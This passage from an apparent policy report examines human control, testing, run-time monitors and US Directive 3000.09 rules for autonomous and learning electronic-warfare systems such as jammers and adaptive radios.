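| Permitted targets | Restrict which emitters the system may act against | The classifier may identify one wrongly |
| Stop command | Lets a person halt the system | It may not get through jamming |
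| Fallback | Sets what the system does after losing contact | An opponent can trigger it by cutting the link |
| Records | Let people review what happened | They come too late to prevent harm |

The limits work better together. A power limit alone does not determine how strong a signal will be at someone else's receiver, because a receiver 1 km away gets 100 times as much power as one 10 km away. If a place limit also keeps the transmitter away from a hospital, planners can calculate the maximum signal strength there. However, jamming or deception of satellite navigation can undermine the place limit by making the system's estimate of its position uncertain or wrong.

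Writing good limits takes people who know both the equipment and the area. The IEEE AESS lecture summary *Cognitive Electronic Warfare (EW) as a Training Aid* predicts that people will move to higher-level functions as the systems improve, and suggests that the need for highly skilled people may even grow. Testers also have to check that the software stays within the limits.

Operators who have a stop command also need to know when to use it and what will happen when they do. For example, silencing a radio stops the interference it causes but also cuts off the people who depend on it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) discusses the idea of human control as a "finger on the button" and finds no specific guidelines for how a person should override a weapon.

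The command may not arrive. If each attempt to send it has a 10% chance of getting through the jamming, ten attempts would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and 30 attempts a 96% chance. But these figures assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently, and jamming that blocks the first will often block the rest. Jamming by the system's own side can cause the same problem, as US jammers did in Iraq.

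One solution is to give the system a permission that expires unless someone renews it, so that it goes silent when it loses contact instead of acting unsupervised. Suppose the operator's equipment sends a renewal every ten seconds, and the system stops after missing six in a row. If half the renewals get through, the chance that any particular six all fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If only a tenth get through, the chance is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

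That is a sensible default for a jammer, where the main danger is that it keeps transmitting when it should not. It suits a protected radio less well, because an opponent could silence the radio by blocking the renewals. The radio could instead fall back on a few tested settings and stop learning until contact returns. That would make it easier to predict, both for its own side and for an opponent who had seen the fallback before.

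Records are useful only if someone can examine them. A radio that hops 2,000 times a second makes 7.2 million hops in an hour, and a reviewer who spent one second on each would need 2,000 hours to check them all. A small random sample may miss a rare fault. If one hop in 10,000 broke a limit, a sample of 1,000 hops would contain no violations about 90% of the time. Software can search the whole record for violations of a known limit, but people still have to look for harm that nobody anticipated when setting the limits, and the transmitter's own record may not show it.

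### How well people supervise fast automation

People who approve or supervise each action may trust the automation too much, which researchers call automation bias. It includes acting on a system's wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no warning.

The clearest military cases come from air defence. According to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Three people died. Breaking Defense reports 11 Patriot launches in all, so about one in five hit an allied aircraft. According to CSET, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and a person approved an attack on a misidentified aircraft, so requiring approval for each action did not prevent the mistake.

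CSET attributes much of the problem to the organisation in which the crews worked. Army guidance made automatic mode the default, critics said that training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged crews to trust the system. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with long experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

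People can also be wrong to distrust a system. More human control would not have helped in 1988, when the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own wrong judgement.

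Kahn and colleagues also tested for both errors in an experiment. In 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, using features such as the shape of the tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The advice was sometimes deliberately wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

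In the easier rounds, the aircraft's features showed the right answer. Across the trials the team counted, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% and the public in 9%. The team estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

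The experiment is weaker evidence of how often people ignore good advice. The paper classes 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's as rejections of correct advice, because the participants did not switch to it. But the total number of trials used for these percentages is close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice. The rejections may therefore include many trials in which people did not switch because they had already chosen the right answer.

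The cadets' military training may explain why they did better, although the three years between the two surveys make this less certain. The task may also have made independent judgement easier than in combat, because participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode starts from the system's assessment, which may make it harder to disagree.

People also seem to supervise machines less carefully when corrections take more effort or approval requests are frequent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, describes a medical radiation machine that often stopped with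 unclear error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. In one case, an operator restarted the machine repeatedly and unknowingly gave a patient several overdoses. An operator who had to approve a jammer's actions every few seconds could develop the same habit.

*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment in which people either chose a route themselves or received one automatically. The automatic route led to better performance but significantly lower awareness of the situation. An operator relying on such automation may do well until it fails, then struggle to take over.

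However, relying on automation is often the right choice. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) had 17 military aviators do several tasks at once with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. The more they relied on the automation, the better they performed. A supervisor therefore has to know when to trust a system. That is harder when the system learns, because its weaknesses may change after the supervisor has become familiar with them.

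There appears to be no published experiment on electronic warfare operators who supervise a learning system, so these results are indirect evidence. Planting errors and counting how many the operators catch could provide better evidence. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes such drills and gives the example of a fictional military command post, where operators would compare the AI's conclusions with other data. If the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, the drill would make supervision look better than it is.

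### Who answers for an effect that nobody chose

Suppose a radio under jamming moves to channel 9 and drowns out a rescue team's call. It acted within its limits, and nobody chose channel 9 at that moment. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm for which no person seems to be fairly to blame. Whether there is a gap here depends on the facts:

- If planners knew that the rescue team used channel 9, they should have put it on the protected list.
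- If channel 9 was on the list and the radio used it anyway, the fault lies with the developers or the people who tested the software.
- If the radio learned to prefer channel 9 because its reward ignored interference, the people who designed and approved the reward have to explain why.
- If the team arrived unannounced an hour earlier, perhaps nobody was to blame. Somebody still has to tell the radio's operators, change the limits and make amends.

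Cowen and Williams place final responsibility with the personnel and commanders who use automated systems. That gives one identifiable person a strong reason to set careful limits. Holding a commander responsible is harder to justify when the commander couldn't have known how the system would behave, for example because the maker had not disclosed what the system was rewarded for.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines four cases, including the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot incidents, and argues that software choices by senior procurement officials and defence contractors were central to the risk of an accident. Ding accepts that human error also played a part. On this view, an inquiry that looked only at what operators did or failed to do would miss decisions that officials and contractors made years earlier.

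*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, takes a stricter position, arguing that handing the decision point to machines would sacrifice accountability for the use of force, which it calls "an unacceptable exchange". The paper is about cognitive warfare, the contest over how people think, but the principle could apply to jamming. It would rule out any fast system if the decision point is each change of waveform, but not if it is the choice of whom to disrupt and within what limits, which a person can still make and answer for.

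Responsibility for that decision is easier to establish if the force records who approved the limits, the reward and each software update, and what those people knew at the time. ARI proposes certification before a contract award, so that the military and Congress can review design choices and learn where a system is most likely to fail. A commander who had that information and still set careless limits would have little excuse. If the maker or the procurement office had withheld it, they would share responsibility for the result.

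## Testing and verifying a system that changes in use

A commander can set sensible limits on a system only if someone has found out how it behaves within them. This work includes verification, which checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification suits the job. Test and evaluation means gathering and judging the evidence for both. For example, a radio's specification might require it to change channel every 10 milliseconds. The radio passes verification if it always does so, but fails validation if the jammers it will meet can find it again in one millisecond.

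The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the US Department of Defense, describes two stages of testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system can meet its design requirements, and operational testing checks whether it serves its intended purpose in the field. For machine learning, the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* says engineers must use test data kept out of training to show that the trained model meets defined safety requirements.

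### Why nobody can test every case

Haigh counted more than 1,000 adjustable parameters in one transceiver. If each had only two values, 1,000 parameters would allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. A laboratory that had tested a million combinations a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10²³ of them.

Testers of ordinary equipment rarely need to try every combination of settings, because many faults come from one setting or from two that clash. Fourteen well-chosen tests are enough to try every pair among 1,000 on-off settings in all four combinations. Choosing a small set of informative tests is part of a discipline called design of experiments.

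This works less well for cognitive electronic warfare, according to *T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020), a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre. Testers don't know in advance which factors matter, and can't assume that behaviour changes smoothly as conditions change. For a system that learns, one of those factors is its history. A lorry that blocks a radio's first message can have a different effect from one that blocks its tenth, and even ten events can happen in more than 3.6 million orders.

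### What a run of successes shows

Testers therefore try a sample of cases and work out what it says about the rest. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, this is the chance that it passes *n* independent trials:

*chance of passing every trial = (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of no errors is about 5%, so it would take about 300 correct answers in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 1% in the F-35's model. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000. If the model fails once, testers need about 475 trials in total to support the 1% claim.

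A 0.1% rate of bad choices may still be too high for fast equipment. A radio that makes ten choices a second would make about 36 bad ones an hour. To show that it makes fewer than one an hour, testers would need about 108,000 trials without a failure. They could collect that many in three hours, but 108,000 choices made in one room against one jammer are far from independent, and they would not reveal a weakness against a different jammer.

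The calculation also assumes that the test conditions resemble those in use, which an opponent can prevent. Suppose a radio fails only when noise on channel 4 is followed within a tenth of a second by noise on channel 9, and this pattern occurs in one test trial in 1,000. The radio has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials. An opponent who discovers the weakness can produce the pattern at will and make the radio fail every time, so the failure rate under test conditions no longer applies.

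Learning undermines the calculation in another way, because the 300 successes apply only to the version that was tested. Engineers can still put an upper limit on the new version's failure rate by comparing its choices with the tested version's. If the tested version fails in at most 1% of situations, and the new one makes a different choice in 2%, the new one can fail in at most 3%. The comparison is easy because both versions can run on recorded signals without transmitting, and nobody has to judge which choice was better. But it covers only single choices in situations like the recorded ones. Once the radio's choices affect what a jammer does next, a small difference can lead to situations that the recordings don't contain.

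A US Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests. It recommends involving testers early and making more use of formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023) had already criticised US practice for relying on a few expensive test events and not explicitly accounting for systems that keep learning after they enter service.

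### Testing how a system learns

Haigh proposes validating the learning process instead of the learned model. Her measures include how fast the system learns, how well it handles unexpected situations, whether it can estimate its own confidence, and how stable it remains as new examples arrive.

One way to test for surprise is to hold some conditions back. In an invented test of a radio, the testers have 12 kinds of jammer. They give the designers nine and keep three secret. Each trial starts from the delivered software and lets the radio learn against one of the three:

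| What the testers measure | How they measure it | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with surprise | Share of messages that get through after an hour | Still close to zero |
| Learning rate | Messages sent before 90% get through | 20 with familiar jammers, 2,000 with new ones |
| Stability | Success when a familiar jammer returns | It has fallen from 95% to 60% |
| Confidence | Predicted success against actual success | The radio predicts 90% and achieves 60% |

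Designers can't maximise all four at once because a radio that learns faster is usually less stable, as the choice of step size showed earlier. The confidence measure lets a radio detect when its predictions are poor, so it can switch to a tested fallback or request help.

In an abstract for a talk on assuring systems that learn during a mission, Haigh argues that this kind of testing has to be automated, closed-loop (like BAE's laboratory tests for ARC) and "multi-resolution". "Multi-resolution" could mean running many quick, coarse simulations and fewer slow, detailed ones.

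The trial calculation then applies to whole learning histories rather than single messages. If the radio is acceptable at the end of all 300 independent histories, testers can say with 95% confidence that it will be unacceptable at the end of fewer than about 1% of histories drawn from the same conditions. If each history is a two-hour mission, this takes 600 hours on one simulator running in real time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 histories and 6,000 hours, or 250 days, although several simulators could share the work.

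This is a claim about the average result of learning, and is little guide to what any particular radio has learned. If an army has 500 radios, a rate just under 1% would still mean that about five could have learned something harmful, and the test can't identify which. If the radios share what they learn, the calculation doesn't apply, because their histories are no longer independent.

The three secret jammers also stand in for every jammer the radio might ever meet, but a real opponent may use one unlike any of the 12. The opponent may also corrupt what the radio learns, as the earlier jammer did by staying silent for 20 messages. Unless the testers include a jammer that does this, a radio could score well on all four measures and still be vulnerable to it.

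Haigh's slides set out what to measure but give no pass marks and no results from equipment in service. They may also contrast the process with the model too sharply, since every radio begins its first mission with a learned model that conventional tests can check for faults. Tate asks for both periodic regression tests, which repeat old tests to see whether anything has got worse, and models that predict how learning after delivery will change behaviour. He points out that operational testing has traditionally judged a system as it is today and has not had to consider how it may change.

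### Monitors that check every action

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by letting the learned part change and putting a simple, fixed part between it and the transmitter. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces one version, called shielding, to the older practices of watching computer programs as they run and supervising the software that controls machinery.

In an invented example, the emergency services use the band from 450.00 to 450.10 MHz. Planners add a margin of 0.02 MHz on each side and limit the radio to 2 watts. A run-time monitor then works like this:

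1. The learning software proposes a signal centred on 449.95 MHz, 0.12 MHz wide, at 5 watts.
2. The monitor calculates that the signal would cover 449.89 to 450.01 MHz.
3. It compares this with the barred range, 449.98 to 450.12 MHz, and finds an overlap.
4. It moves the centre to 449.92 MHz, so that the signal ends at 449.98, and cuts the power to 2 watts.
5. The radio transmits, and a small receiver beside the antenna measures what came out.
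6. The monitor tells the learning software which settings the radio really used.

Without the last step, a successful message would count in favour of 449.95 MHz, and the software would propose it more often.

An engineer can prove that this monitor works by checking two comparisons, one for each edge of the barred range. The proof covers every possible proposal, so it holds whatever the learning software has learned. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) makes the same point about mobile networks, where engineers verify only the fallback and the rule for switching to it. Al-Eryani notes, however, that the guarantee depends on accurate measurements.

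Monitors differ in how they handle a bad proposed command. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects or replaces the command, from a safety filter, which changes it as little as possible, as in step 4. Under runtime assurance, a trusted backup takes over when the learning software leaves the conditions approved for it. For a radio, the backup could be a fixed list of tested channels. The paper stresses that an alarm is not enough, because something has to be ready to take control.

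The backup also has to take over early enough. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a monitor predicts a safety-critical quantity one step ahead from its present value, rate of change and acceleration. In an invented example, the quantity is at 8 and rising by 20 per second, with an acceleration of 40 per second squared. Its predicted value a tenth of a second later is 8 + 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 40 × 0.1² = 10.2. If the threshold is 10, the backup takes over now. The designers set the threshold below the point at which the backup would be too weak to correct the problem.

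Limits can combine to leave the system with no permitted action. If a protected list rules out eight of a radio's ten channels and a local rule bars the other two, a monitor that only rejects proposals will reject them all. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield "non-blocking" if it can never reach a state where no action is permitted, and proves that every non-blocking shield can be put into practice. A radio can always stop transmitting, but its designers have to decide whether that is acceptable when someone may be calling for help.

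### Building the limit into the learning

Designers can also apply a limit while the software learns, which engineers call constrained learning. The simplest way is to penalise violations, but this doesn't guarantee that the radio will obey the limit. If heavy jamming makes every permitted channel score −1, and the barred one scores +1 less a penalty of 0.5, the radio will learn to use the barred channel. A huge penalty would stop it from preferring that channel but not from trying it. A radio that makes 2,000 hops a second and chooses at random among ten channels 1% of the time will try the barred one twice a second on average.

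Removing the barred channel from the list of choices prevents both problems. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automates this when the danger depends on where an action may lead. The software builds a model of the surroundings, calculates the risk of each action in each situation, and hides from the learner any action that is too risky.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a slippery grid to a goal without sliding into lava. The researchers trained it without a shield and with shields set to risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The threshold determined the minimum distance the shield made the agent keep from the lava. In another experiment, an adversary chased the agent, and the shield allowed no risk of capture even if the adversary made the best possible moves. The agent could therefore concentrate on its task instead of learning by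 trial and error how to avoid capture.

The second experiment more closely resembles a radio under jamming, but in both experiments the software had a great advantage because it was given the rules of the grid. Nobody can give a radio an equally reliable model of an opponent. Small risks also add up. If each of 100 decisions carried an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

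### Which limits a monitor can check

The emergency-channel monitor is easy to prove correct because both the proposal and the limit are numbers inside the radio. Other limits depend on measurements or guesses:

| Limit | What the monitor has to go on | How reliable the check is |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency and power settings | Numbers in the software | Exact |
| Frequency and power transmitted | A measurement at the antenna | Within the known error of the instrument |
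| Time | A clock | Exact if the clock is right |
| Place | A navigation estimate | An opponent can disturb it |
| Permitted target | A classifier's answer | As good as the classifier |
| Effect on a distant receiver | No direct measurement | An estimate only |

Designers can easily allow for a known error. If a power meter can be wrong by 5%, they can set the limit 5% lower. Allowing for an unknown receiver is much harder. Suppose a radio transmitting at 1 watt would cause 4 units of interference at an unobstructed distance of 1 km, and a rescue team's receiver can tolerate 1 unit. If the team could be anywhere beyond 1 km, the designers can limit the radio to a quarter of a watt.

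But if the team is actually 5 km away, 6.25 watts would have been acceptable, and the radio is using only a twenty-fifth of that. Even a quarter of a watt may be too much, because a reflection as strong as the direct signal can raise the received power up to fourfold. The monitor can check exactly whether the radio stays below a quarter of a watt, but it can't check whether the rescue team can hear its calls.

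Civilian spectrum sharing deals with this by giving the decision to a central coordinator with more information than any one radio has. In the US Citizens Broadband Radio Service at 3.5 GHz, military radars have first claim on the band, followed by companies that bought licences at auction and then everyone else, as *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) describes. Central databases assign channels and power limits to the users other than the radars. A radio in a war has no such coordinator, and the people it might disturb have good reason to hide their locations.

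Monitors can also cause faults. Tate warns that interactions between monitors and the main system add complexity and need more testing. A monitor that reads the same faulty data as the learning software may make the same mistake, so *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that layers of protection use partly independent evidence. The receiver beside the antenna in step 5, for example, provides such evidence because it measures the signal itself instead of relying on the settings.

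To address the limits of any single method, Tate proposes an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. For the radio, the claim might be that it will not disturb the emergency channel. A proof would support the part about the monitor, measurements would support the part about the transmitter, and a record of recent checks would show that the list of protected channels is up to date. A reviewer could then see that the argument fails if the list is out of date, even if the proof is sound.

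### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules on testing weapons with autonomous functions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Paragraph 1.2.a.(1) requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these must give "sufficient confidence" that the system will work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures; that it will complete engagements within the time, area and other limits its commanders and operators intend, or else stop or ask for further input; and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

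Section 3 of the directive adds more specific duties:

- Before a system enters service, testers must analyse unexpected behaviour that emerges from its interactions, and confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".
- After initial operational testing, further changes must go through appropriate verification and testing to show that they have not degraded critical safety features.
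- That testing must identify any new "operating states", and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can require extra tests of each one.
- If a change affects how the system moves between operating states, it may need a new operational test of the whole system.
- The service that owns the system must arrange monitoring, to detect when changes in its design or surroundings call for more testing.

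For systems that need senior review, officials must also verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

These duties are easy to apply to a threat library or a retrained classifier, because each update produces a new version that somebody can test at a definite point. They are harder to apply to a system that changes itself. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and its testing rules don't mention learning during use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* interprets the rules broadly, saying that a change to the operating state, for example through machine learning, would require the system to go through testing and evaluation again.

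Taken literally, a duty to retest after "changes to the system" would rule out most in-mission learning. A radio that updates its channel values after every message would need a new test each time. On a narrower reading, only engineers make such changes, and learning is part of the behaviour they have already tested. That makes the duty workable, but a system could then drift far from the tested version without triggering a retest.

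A compromise would be to approve a range of learned values, treat the whole range as one tested state, and require a retest if the system leaves it. For a radio with two channel values, testers could try the extremes of both. The last layer of the neural network described earlier has 1,290 adjustable numbers, which gives about 10³⁸⁸ combinations of extremes, too many to test. Limits on what the system does, enforced by a monitor, are easier to test than limits on what it has learned. The director of operational testing has considerable freedom to choose among these approaches, since the directive calls for testing that is "appropriate and tailored".

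The directive may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that tasks the Pentagon with rewriting it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

A separate memo, signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September 2026, has already made it harder to require repeat reviews of counter-drone equipment, some of which uses jamming. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". The rule saves time when two services buy identical equipment, but if the equipment learns, someone has to notice that it has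 changed before anyone can decide whether the change is material.

### Ranges, simulators and secret threats

To be realistic, a test against an adaptive adversary needs a stand-in that behaves like a real one. Outdoor ranges let testers use real equipment over real terrain, but they can transmit only where and when they won't disturb other users of the spectrum. An opponent may also be listening, so armed forces have a reason to test their best techniques indoors. Flying aircraft for 3,000 independent trials would also be extremely expensive, so most of the evidence has to come from simulators.

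Mobility Engineering's *How to Test a Cognitive EW System* explains that to simulate a cognitive opponent, a simulator has to imitate AI-based threats across gigahertz of bandwidth, model in detail how their signals travel, and respond as fast as real equipment would. Testers can reduce the work by describing each pulse with a few numbers, such as its frequency and length, but according to the article, these may not capture everything a cognitive threat can transmit.

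A simulator handles far less data if it stores a few numbers for each pulse instead of raw I/Q samples. A billion samples a second, at four bytes each, produce 4 gigabytes a second. If the same signals contain 100,000 pulses a second and the simulator stores five four-byte numbers for each, it handles 2 megabytes a second, or 2,000 times less. But if a radar's pulses contain an internal pattern, the five numbers leave it out. The system under test then can't learn the pattern or be confused by it, though either might happen in the field.

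Extra trials don't correct a mistake in the simulator. If the simulated jammer takes 50 milliseconds to react and the real one takes 5, all 3,000 trials contain the same error. The testers would report a failure rate below 0.1%, but that rate would apply only to the slower jammer.

Simulators are better at searching for weaknesses. Tate describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which learns how a system's performance varies with test conditions and then concentrates its tests where performance changes steeply. If a radio delivers 95% of its messages at one noise level and 20% at the next, the tool would run more tests between the two. Because it chooses tests this way, the share that fail is a poor guide to how often the radio would fail in normal use. The tool can also miss an isolated fault in a region where performance otherwise looks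 steady.

Because details of real radars and jammers are secret, testers have to base the simulated opponent on intelligence, which may be incomplete. An opponent may also hold back some modes until wartime. If designers and testers use the same intelligence, a system can pass because both groups made the same wrong assumption. Testers can reduce this risk by developing some simulated opponents separately and keeping them from the designers, as with the three secret jammers.

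### What auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government programmes for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's use of AI on 14 October 2026. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects, whose tasks included identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

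Ten projects are too few to support a percentage for the whole department, and some were at an early stage, when officials might reasonably not know yet. The principles are also non-binding guidance in a memo. But a service would rely on monitoring after deployment to detect that a learning system had moved away from its tested behaviour, and Directive 3000.09 requires such monitoring for weapon systems.

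The office responsible for the principles was also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A working council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

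Neither account of the GAO report mentions electronic warfare equipment, so the report is only indirect evidence about jammers. A direct audit of jammers would run a unit returning from service and the version that passed its tests on the same signals, and count how often they responded differently. The owners would need to have kept a copy of the tested version and a record of what the unit had learned.

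## Which rules apply to autonomous jamming

Directive 3000.09 requires testing for every weapon system within its scope, but senior review for only some of them. Whether an autonomous jammer needs that review depends on a one-sentence exemption. The exemption refers to another directive, which has its own exclusion for jamming, so the answer is unclear.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense applies the 2023 directive to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force". Kinetic force works by physical impact, as a bullet does, and jamming is a standard example of non-kinetic force. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, but this exclusion probably does not cover jammers, because the department's *Electronic Warfare (EW) Policy* (2014) includes electronic attack among its "weapon systems".

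Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flight of aircraft is a specific group, but a type of aircraft is not. A jammer ordered to suppress three identified radars is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to suppress every radar of a certain model is autonomous.

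Designers of both kinds of system must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each action, so authorised limits on the system's actions can satisfy the rule if they are tight enough. Trained operators must also be able to see which actions the system will perform and which are left to them. This is harder if the way the system chooses actions changes during a mission.

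Senior review comes on top of these duties. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and a slightly different group must approve it again before fielding. Four kinds of system are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapon systems
- operator-supervised systems that defend crewed vehicles or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging materiel (equipment rather than people)
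- operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging materiel
- autonomous systems that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets in accordance with DoDD 3000.03E".

### The exemption and the directive behind it

The last item, paragraph 1.2.d.(4), seems to have been written for jammers. The Department of Defense did have them in mind in 2012, when the equivalent paragraph gave "some forms of electronic attack" as its example. The 2023 version drops those words without explanation.

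Directive 3000.03E is the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013). It covers weapons designed and mainly used to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. Paragraph 2.b.(2) excludes a list of electronic warfare capabilities, including electromagnetic deception, interference and jamming. The exemption therefore requires jamming to be "in accordance with" a policy that does not cover jamming.

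If the exemption covers only weapons that Directive 3000.03E governs, an autonomous jammer falls outside it and needs senior review. One argument for this reading is that the 2023 directive requires legal reviews to follow 3000.03E "where applicable" but omits those words from the exemption. The exemption would still serve a purpose, since it could cover devices the exclusion does not name, such as a microwave device that stalls a car's engine.

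But "in accordance with" might mean only that a weapon must comply with whatever 3000.03E requires of it. 3000.03E requires nothing of a jammer, so a jammer would comply automatically and be exempt. The 2012 wording supports this interpretation, as does the flow chart in the 2023 directive, where the only test is whether the weapon applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A programme office that followed the chart would probably conclude that its jammer was exempt.

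Officials may well apply the exemption that way, but the text does not settle the matter, and there is little public evidence of how they apply it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process. The directive calls for officials to document each decision that a system is exempt, but it does not require them to publish it.

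An exempt jammer still needs testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment, but it avoids scrutiny by officials from outside the service that wants it. Those officials have to verify, among other things, that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". No other part of the directive explicitly requires that check, although a legal review would partly cover it.

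The uncertainty matters less for a jammer that protects its own aircraft from an incoming missile, because the exemptions for supervised defence probably cover it. But a system counts as operator-supervised only if its operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, and a stop button that takes eight seconds to work may not meet that test. The wording of paragraph 1.2.d.(4) matters most for jammers that search for their own targets or operate without supervision.

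### Hard cases

The following table applies the 2023 text to seven cases:

| Case | Does the directive apply? | Does it require senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A radio changes channel to keep its link | No | No |
| An uncrewed aircraft jams a radar that an operator selected | Yes | No |
| An uncrewed aircraft selects radars to jam | Very probably | Unclear, unless it is supervised and defending something |
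| A jammer passes a radar's position to a missile | Yes | Not if an operator selects the target |
| A radio signal delivers a cyber effect | Not if it counts as a cyberspace capability | No, if excluded |
| Jamming makes a drone fall on people | Yes | Depends on the intended use |
| Engineers change an approved jammer's algorithm | Yes | Only if the change goes beyond the approval |

A radio that changes channel applies no force to anyone, so it is hard to call it a weapon system, even if it learns to use channel 9 and drowns out a rescue team's transmissions. The directive's duties would therefore not apply, although the harm could be as serious as harm from a jammer. Other rules would apply, including the electronic warfare policy's requirement to evaluate interference between US and allied equipment.

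The directive excludes "unarmed platforms" without defining "unarmed", so it is unclear whether it covers the uncrewed aircraft. An aircraft that carries only a jammer has no bombs or missiles. But if electronic attack equipment is a weapon system, the aircraft is armed, and excluding the aircraft would defeat the purpose of covering non-kinetic force.

When a jammer also locates targets for a missile, its mistakes become more serious. If it misidentifies a civilian radar and jams it for 20 minutes, the radar works again afterwards, but a missile guided by the same mistake may kill the radar's crew. The directive treats a system that suggests targets as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets the weapon engages. If software also selects the targets, the jammer and missile together apply lethal force and can't use the non-lethal exemption.

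The two parts could also reach the field separately, as an exempt jammer and an approved missile that a software update later connects. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt system in a way that goes beyond its exemption, but somebody has to notice that the update does this. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Connecting the jammer to the missile would then itself be a reason for review.

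The exclusion for cyberspace capabilities is broader than the exemption from senior review because it removes every requirement in the directive, including the human-judgment rule. Suppose a transmitter can either drown out a drone's control link with noise or send the drone a command to land. The noise is jamming, but the command might count as a cyber operation, even though both stop the drone. The directive's glossary doesn't define the boundary between the two. A developer could therefore avoid the autonomy rules by labeling the system a cyberspace capability, although separate cyber policies would then apply.

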